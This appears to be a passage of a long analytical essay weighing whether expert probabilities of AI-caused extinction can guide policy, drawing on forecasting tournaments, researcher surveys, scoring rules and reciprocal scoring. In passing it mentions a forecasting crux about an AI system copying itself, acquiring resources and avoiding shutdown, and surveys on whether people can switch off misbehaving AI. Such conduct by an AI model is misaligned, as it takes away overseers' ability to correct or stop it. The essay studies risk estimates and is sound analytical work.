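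Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

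Scientists can reduce the problem but not remove it. They can use retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. The rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A better remedy is to find several independent arguments. Physicists expected any black hole made in the Geneva collider to evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they had reasons to think a stable black hole would keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes of the dangerous kind did not exist.

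### Whether this makes every forecast a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's version of the same point and draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that if forecasters must allow for the chance that their model is wrong, their final forecasts are "guaranteed to be guesses", because no model can calculate the chance of its own failure or the risk that would remain if it failed. Lewis and colleagues also wrote in 1978 that nobody can calculate the probability that a model is right, and that experienced people have to judge it.

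AI extinction forecasts do rely on judgement, but so do many other risk estimates. If a single input chosen by judgement made a whole forecast a guess, the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth would also be a guess, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroid estimates.

The formula suggests a better way to distinguish estimates, by how likely their arguments are to be faulty. The chance of disaster given a faulty argument must be between 0 and 1, so the second half of the formula adds at most the chance that the argument is faulty. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something was wrong with the astronomers' 3.1% for asteroid 2024 YR4. The full probability then stays between 3.1% and 3.2%, whatever the risk would be in that case. If a forecaster instead gives the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% an even chance of being sound, the full probability could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%,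 and the forecaster has to choose a point in that range by judgement.

The collider is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because a 0.3% chance of error in the safety argument is more than a million times the calculated risk. Any estimate of the full probability therefore relies on judgement almost as heavily as a forecast of AI extinction does. The physicists still have an advantage, because they can replace a weak step with a better one or add an independent argument based on astronomical observations.

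### Judged parts and a judged whole

How much a bad judgement distorts an estimate also depends on whether the estimate's parts are added or multiplied. The 1975 reactor researchers added up many separate paths to a meltdown. If one path based on judgement made up a tenth of the total, and its true risk was ten times higher, the chance of a meltdown would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10,500. Carlsmith multiplies his factors along a single path, so a tenfold error in any one changes the whole result tenfold.

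Engineers can also replace judgements with measurements as they learn more. They used the German shutdown fault to improve their estimate of one part of the reactor calculation long before anyone could test the overall result. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory correctly predicts the frequency of smaller disasters, which is possible for reactors and asteroids. No tested theory yet connects small AI incidents to a permanent loss of control.

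Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast therefore holds for most accepted estimates. Officials who rely on reactor studies or ordinary insurance prices can point to parts that others have checked, and they will probably find out if an important part is wrong. They cannot do this for Carlsmith's 5%, even though both kinds of estimate contain judgement.

The contrast is much weaker for the most extreme outcomes in climate science and physics. GlobalMass advises coastal communities not to rule out a rise of more than 2 metres this century, although the experts' test could not show that they were right about collapsing ice cliffs. A town that leaves room to raise its sea wall later acts partly on a judgement that nobody can yet check. If Narayanan and Kapoor accept that decision, they cannot reject every policy use of an untested probability. They can still say that the town can support its decision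 with measurements of melting ice, and that a higher wall costs far less than halting AI development.

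## How far expert estimates disagree and what that shows

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters of AI extinction are guessing. As evidence, they cite how much the forecasters disagree, since people with real knowledge of a risk should at least roughly agree about it. Published estimates do vary widely, but some of the variation exists because forecasters answered different questions.

### The 2022 tournament

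Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that 169 forecasters took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within about a year. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. The organisers offered money for persuading others.

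AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert said 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' graph.

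Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. That comparison sets a high estimate from one group against a low estimate from the other, and the medians differ only by a factor of eight. But the AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves despite their specialist knowledge, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower one.

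The AI experts and the superforecasters spent four months reading and debating each other's arguments, but neither group changed its estimates much. This is strange in theory, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people must have the same estimate if they start with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate (and knows that the other knows, and so on). People who still disagree must have started with different beliefs, or must doubt that the other side is reasoning well.

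Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, which is easier to do when forecasts can't be checked for decades. The researchers found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that these people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

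### The follow-up collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The gap is wider than in the tournament because the organisers chose people for their opposing views, so it does not show how far apart experts usually are.

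The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each participant estimated the probability of a yes and how likely they would consider extinction after a yes or a no. By these estimates, one of the top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

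Both groups thought very capable AI was likely to exist by 2100. They disagreed less about the next few years than about what would happen afterwards and how to reason when nobody has seen anything similar. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before they would abandon that assumption. The concerned participants thought it plainly dangerous to create something more intelligent than people, and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. The researchers concluded that the groups' worldviews differed on more than AI.

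The groups' estimates were closer for the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the original gap may have been about timing, with the sceptics expecting disaster to take longer. But this question also covered outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe, so the answers don't show how much of the gap was about timing.

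### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question has no deadline, and it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

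AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The narrower question should have received the lower answer, because loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. The respondents were different people, and many chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The inconsistency is still a reason not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys.

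*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' next survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the answers may not represent the rest.

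The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. This could reflect a modest increase in concern that moved the median from one popular round number to another.

### Panels that asked about smaller disasters

In 2026 two expert panels published estimates for harms short of extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Narayanan advises, estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100. The estimate is 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The 10% threshold is over 800 million deaths, which would still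 leave most people alive.

MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously and saw each other's reasons between rounds. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

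Much of the difference between the two panels comes from how they define a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, but it counts only disasters at least 800 times as deadly as the MIT threshold. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also forecast a less severe event, in which AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it comes at all, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

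Some real disagreement probably remains. If the MIT panel's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers do not imply a figure that high. But those answers seem hard to reconcile with a 16% chance of a less severe event, unless the experts thought that action over the next five years would prevent most of the harm.

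The main medians measure quite different things:

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, follow-up collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Concerned group, follow-up collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
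| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Longitudinal panel, slow AI progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Longitudinal panel, rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

Journalists can easily overlook these differences. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions the 2022 tournament alongside the MIT panel and gives the tournament's extinction estimate as near 3%. That figure is the AI experts' median. The article omits the superforecasters' estimate, which was about an eighth as high.

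### What divides the experts

Experts disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. The longitudinal panel's estimate is five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, so two people who shared the panel's view of the danger at each speed could still differ by a factor of five. But in the follow-up collaboration, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptical group's, and different expectations about speed are very unlikely to explain all of that gap.

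Researchers also disagree about whether AI could start improving itself rapidly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their own products.

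Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two groups. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to disagree on both points. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5 and did not ask for extinction probabilities. Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.29 to the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and other academics gave it 2.93.

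The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek things like their own survival. Field thinks this suggests that explaining basic concepts better could help resolve the disagreement, but months of explanation changed few minds in the 2022 tournament. Worry could equally lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the danger. The sample also contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

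Even so, Field's respondents agreed more on whether catastrophic risks deserved attention than on how large those risks were. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, 43% thought others overstated them.

### From disagreement to unreliability

When forecasters disagree widely, some of them must be far from the right answer. If one estimate is *k* times another, at least one is wrong by a factor of √*k* or more, whatever the right answer is. If the right answer is the geometric mean of the two estimates, both are off by a factor of √*k*, and any other answer is further from one of them.

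The quartiles of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament were 0.25% and 12%, and the geometric mean of these is about 1.7%. If the right answer is 1.7% or higher, the lowest quarter of the experts were too low by a factor of about seven or more. If it is 1.7% or lower, the highest quarter were too high by at least as much. So at least a quarter of the experts were wrong by a factor of about seven or more, and an official who picked one at random would have at least a one in four chance of an error that large.

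The calculation cannot show which quarter was wrong, so the disagreement is no more a reason to dismiss an estimate of 12% than one of 0.25%. The calculation also cannot show that the median was wrong, because the people in the middle may have been right.

It also assumes that the evidence supports one probability better than any other. If rational belief requires only consistency, the participants may all have reasoned well from different starting beliefs. This helps the forecasters more than it helps officials who want to use their forecasts, because a government that acted on the concerned group's 20% would have to explain to the public why it chose that group's starting beliefs over the sceptics'.

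Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the longitudinal panel's forecasts and found that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if one expert expects an AI milestone in 2035, another expects it in 2045, and each gives a standard deviation of five years, the variance is 25 within each forecast and 25 between them. The total is 50, so the combined standard deviation is about seven years. An official who consulted only one of these experts would be too confident about the date.

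Close agreement would not prove that the forecasters knew anything. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the tournament's published medians may now anchor later forecasts. For questions that take too long to resolve, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. If the tournament were repeated, participants might find it safest to stay near the published medians of 0.38% or 3%. The estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI.

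The figure of 10% appears often in expert estimates. Hubinger's estimate was above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% in video interviews that Smartmania describes. The median researcher in the 2024 survey gave 10% for an outcome wider than extinction. These people may have reached the same number independently, or 10% may be a natural choice for a risk that seems unlikely but alarming.

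In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts by a group of leading language models. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, including articles that quote human forecasts, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they were right.

### Nuclear war in the same tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast the effects of nuclear war, which helps to show whether the disagreement about AI was unusual. For each danger, the organisers compared superforecasters with experts in that field:

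| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills over 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups disagreed much more about an AI catastrophe than about a nuclear one. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since nuclear weapons exist and scientists have studied their effects for eighty years, while forecasters must guess what a dangerous AI would be like. For extinction, however, the relative gap was almost the same for AI and nuclear war. A nuclear war that kills nearly everyone is also unlike anything people have observed, and knowledge of warheads and fallout apparently did not reduce the disagreement.

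Anyone who rejects AI extinction probabilities only because superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of eight must reject nuclear extinction probabilities for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, because governments do not need to know the probability that nuclear war would cause extinction. They can justify arms control by the harm a single warhead would do to a city, which is much better understood.

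### When the disagreement matters

A wide range of expert estimates need not prevent a decision, and the same is true of a wide range of reference classes. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies because both are far too high. IDM likewise notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, so a regulator who used one would respond the same way to 15% and 40%.

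How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government would pay for it if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 10,000. The programme would then be worthwhile at any risk of 0.1% or more. The sceptical group's 0.12% just passes, and so does every higher median in the tournament and its follow-up, so the disagreement hardly affects this decision. A halt to AI development that also removed a tenth of the risk but cost a hundred times as much would be worthwhile only at a risk of 10% or more. The concerned group would support the halt, while the median AI expert and the median superforecaster would oppose it, so the decision would depend on whose estimate the government used.

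Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this takes the estimates too seriously. If every estimate is a guess, most of them being above a threshold shows only that most forecasters guessed high. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero.

Low estimates are also a problematic guide to policy because some forecasters may expect little harm only if governments act. Another of Hanania's readers raised this possibility, and the longitudinal panel provides some evidence for it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a minister used such low estimates to justify doing nothing, one of the assumptions behind them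 would no longer hold.

Researchers can also agree about policy when they disagree about probabilities. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone might hold that view whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 50%, or because of other dangers. The survey result gives officials some information about what researchers want, but it does not supply the missing justification for any particular probability.

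### Combining the estimates

An official who cannot tell which forecaster is right might combine their estimates, most simply by averaging them. The collaboration's medians of 0.12% and 20% average to about 10%.

Another method uses odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

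√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The first method gives a result six times as high as the second from the same two numbers. In the example above, an official who used the average could just about justify the halt, and one who used the geometric mean could not come close.

As with Bates's simulations, the ordinary average is the one to use for expected deaths if the official thinks one group is right but can't tell which. If she thinks both groups measured the same thing imperfectly, and one is likely to be too low by about the same factor as the other is too high, the geometric mean is more natural.

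The geometric mean also deals better with new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a laboratory accident triples the odds of catastrophe. The official gets 4.9% whether she triples each group's odds before combining them or triples the combined odds. With the ordinary average, she gets about 22% if she triples first and about 25% if she combines first. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely confident answers. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the combined estimate would have fallen to about 0.0016%, even with the other group still at 20%, and a single answer of zero would have made it zero. The median of a large group avoids both problems because it ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, but it also discards any knowledge behind those answers.

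There is good evidence that combining forecasts helps on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers are now known. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming nothing would change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extending existing trends.

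Combining estimates works when people make different mistakes. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a country fair. The median was 1,207 pounds, and the official weight was 1,198. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, so the upper quartile was about 6% above the lower one. Many of the visitors had seen other oxen weighed and could learn from their own mistakes. Among the tournament's AI experts, the upper quartile was 48 times the lower one, and none of them had ever seen an outcome of the kind they were forecasting.

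Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that most forecasters might share the same biases, which no amount of combining can remove. The arithmetic supports them. If every forecaster's error consists of a shared part *b* and an independent part with standard deviation *s*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

A larger survey reduces random error but not a bias that the respondents share. If a hundred bathroom scales all read two kilograms too heavy, their average will be steady but still two kilograms too heavy. The 1,489 answers to AI Impacts' question can likewise show precisely what the researchers who replied believe, even if that belief is wrong.

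They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect numbers from researchers and publish the totals. They are less critical of the 2022 tournament, because its participants had to explain their forecasts in writing that anyone can read. The distinction is sensible, since an official cannot examine the reasoning behind a bare percentage. But the formula does not show that *b* is large, or whether it makes the estimates too high or too low. Galton could find this out for guesses of an ox's weight by comparing them with the reading on the scale.

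## Whether a forecasting record can vouch for an extinction estimate

An official who can't check a forecast can still ask how well the forecaster has done before. Most people who trust the weather forecast couldn't follow the calculations behind it, but they know it is usually right. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that track records have proved invaluable for geopolitical forecasts, but deny that one can support an AI extinction probability.

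### The alien landing

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record can't vouch for an estimate of AI extinction, because extinction is too unlike anything on which forecasters have earned their reputations. They would not change their minds about aliens if a forecaster who had called many elections correctly announced, without offering evidence, that aliens would land on Earth within a year. Skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting an alien landing.

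The example is a little unfair, since readers already have strong reasons to doubt that aliens will land. But the point also holds for an ordinary danger. If the same forecaster announced that a bridge was about to collapse, the city would ask an engineer to inspect it before closing the road for long.

Forecasting skill carries over between some subjects. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) note in *Reciprocal Scoring* that superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated on questions ranging from elections and pandemics to the behaviour of simulated societies. Superforecasters' training teaches general habits, such as combining different kinds of information and watching for their own biases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these habits help in geopolitics, but they argue that no amount of training produces a good forecast when there is little useful evidence.

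### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecasting record would be an unreliable guide to estimates of rare events even if it covered similar subjects. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better overall score. A might have earned that score on everyday questions while overestimating rare events ten-thousandfold. They claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises this kind of error.

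Their thought experiment involves two other forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

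The answer depends on whether the test uses the Brier score, which is based on squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, or the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose an event cannot happen. F gives it a probability of 0 and gets a perfect score. G gives it 1% and loses about 0.01 under the logarithmic score (ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01) and 0.01² = 0.0001 under the Brier score. If G's lowest forecast is ε, her loss on tail events (those with a true probability below ε) is therefore roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score.

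Only a fraction ε of all events are in the tail, and F and G both give the true probability for the rest. Averaged across all events, F's advantage over G shrinks to the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score.

F's advantage also has to stand out from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, whatever the value of ε. The average of *N* scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*), which must be much smaller than F's advantage. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of forecasts required. The number therefore grows in proportion to

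1/(ε²)² = 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, and 1/(ε³)² = 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, these come to a hundred million and a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether she systematically overestimates rare risks.

Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out constant factors. Including those factors gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, so the thought experiment is slightly stronger, on its own assumptions, than they claim.

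### The same test with shared questions

Narayanan and Kapoor's result depends mostly on one of those assumptions, that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". By chance, F might get more events with a true probability near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. Nearly all the luck in the comparison comes from such differences, and hardly any from the tail. These differences could easily hide a small difference in skill between the two forecasters.

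The new calculation below changes the setup so that F and G answer the same questions. They then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and these scores cancel out. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their published critics have made this calculation.

Under the logarithmic score, F's average lead per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of that lead is also about ε²/4. After *N* questions, the expected total lead is *N*ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(*N*ε²/4). For F to be ahead with a probability of 95%, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

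*N* = 4 × 1.645² ÷ ε² ≈ 10.8 ÷ ε².

For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions, including 1,080 in the tail. This is slightly too low because the formula approximates luck with a bell curve, which fits poorly when only about five of the tail events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000 questions, with 1,400 in the tail. For the Brier score, the simple formula gives a similar number, about 81,000. Under both rules, the requirement now grows as 1/ε² and is roughly ten million times smaller than the trillion forecasts.

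A hundred thousand questions is still far more than any person could answer carefully. But F and G agree on 99% of them, so an organiser testing judgement of rare events could ask only the thousand or so in the tail.

The thought experiment also tests for a milder fault than the one Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Because the true probabilities are spread evenly, half of the events in the tail have a true probability above 0.5%, and G overestimates those by less than a factor of two. Only one event in a million has a true probability below one in a million. A forecaster who regularly overestimates by a factor of thousands is much easier to detect than G.

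### What a run of non-events can show

Suppose forecasters A and B both consider 300 independent events. A gives each a 1% chance, B gives each a chance of one in a million, and none of them happens. If A's probabilities were right, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If B's were right, it would be 99.97%. The result therefore favours B by about 20 to 1. The logarithmic score gives the same ratio, since B finishes about 3 points ahead and *e*³ is about 20.

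The number of events needed for odds of 20 to 1 depends mostly on the higher estimate:

| Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Independent events needed, if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 30 |
| 3% | 0.38% | about 110 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 30,000 |

The second row uses the medians that AI experts and superforecasters gave for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament. Testing disagreements of that size would take no more questions than a large forecasting tournament asks. For much smaller probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a record is almost useless. The 300 non-events don't confirm B's estimate of one in a million either. If each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would still be a 74% chance that none of them happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have a record almost as good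 as B's.

The events also have to be independent. Suppose A and B forecast whether each of 300 banks will fail this year. Calm financial markets could keep all of them open, and B would then deserve much less credit than 20 to 1.

The comparability requirement is much harder to meet. An organiser could easily find 300 unlikely political events, such as the fall of a particular government next month. If none happened, officials would learn that A exaggerates the probability of unlikely political events, and they might reasonably suspect that she does the same for other unlikely events. But A could have a specific reason for her 1% on AI that has nothing to do with governments falling, such as the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than people. Nobody has a set of 300 events that resemble AI extinction in that respect. The alien example therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's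 conclusion better than the mathematics of F and G does.

It also applies to low estimates. B's excellent record on politics would not show that AI extinction has a one-in-a-million chance.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Organisers also need a way to reward careful work on questions whose answers come too late. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for accuracy at the end of the quarter, the employee gets paid only if the firm survives, so his best strategy is to report a probability of zero. A forecaster of human extinction has the same incentive to report zero.

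Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. She expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, so her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth.

Forecasters rewarded for giving the same answer could agree on one without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could win by all answering 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling,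 they have to do it too to match that forecaster's answer.

Karger and colleagues also describe the method mathematically. A forecaster who puts in effort *e* receives a signal equal to the true answer plus a random error. The error averages zero and has a variance of 1/*e*, so doubling her effort halves the variance. Since everyone's errors average zero, her signal is her best guess of both the truth and what the others will report, so she reports it.

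That step assumes that the forecasters' errors average zero. If they share a bias, perhaps because they have all read the same persuasive book, each forecaster's signal is still her best guess of what the others will report, so she still reports it. A bigger prize would make them work harder and agree more closely, but neither that nor a larger survey would remove the bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor identify two assumptions in the method. The first is that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the true answer, which they doubt for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other's forecasts than to seek the true answer, which became doubtful once the tournament's medians were public.

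Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language may ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for public articles if the person who finds one tells the rest of the team, but it would not work for an AI company's unpublished safety tests, which outside forecasters have no chance of finding.

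### What the validation tested

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers offered one randomly chosen group prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, and another prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. They told a third group that its prizes would be drawn at random.

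On the main measure, the median participant in the Brier group did 0.53 standard deviations better than the control group's average, compared with 0.52 in the reciprocal group and 0.34 in the control group. The difference between the Brier and reciprocal groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also graded how well people described their uncertainty, the Brier group did slightly but significantly better than the reciprocal group. Both of these groups did better than the control group on both measures.

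This is good evidence that people make an effort when their reward depends on matching skilled forecasters. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom the researchers rewarded for matching real outcomes rather than for predicting the participants. The participants could therefore reasonably treat the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth, whereas two teams forecasting extinction would only be predicting each other.

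In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so Lehmann treats this study as a demonstration of the method, not a test of its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the evidence when they write that reciprocal scoring did as well as traditional scoring in settings such as the Covid policies, because the comparison with traditional scoring came from the ten short-term questions.

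Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for policy use. In one experiment with a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee were more honest. That experiment made cheating unusually easy, because participants played many rounds and had only two possible answers. Lehmann also cites a more encouraging 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, in which people forecast low-probability events more accurately when they were rewarded for matching a combined forecast than when they had no incentive.

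In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. They argue that it could save many lives even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only for the next one to five years. That is a sensible reason to use it, but it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the chance of extinction by 2100. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, the method doesn't solve the lack of a reference class or the problem of rare events.

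### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

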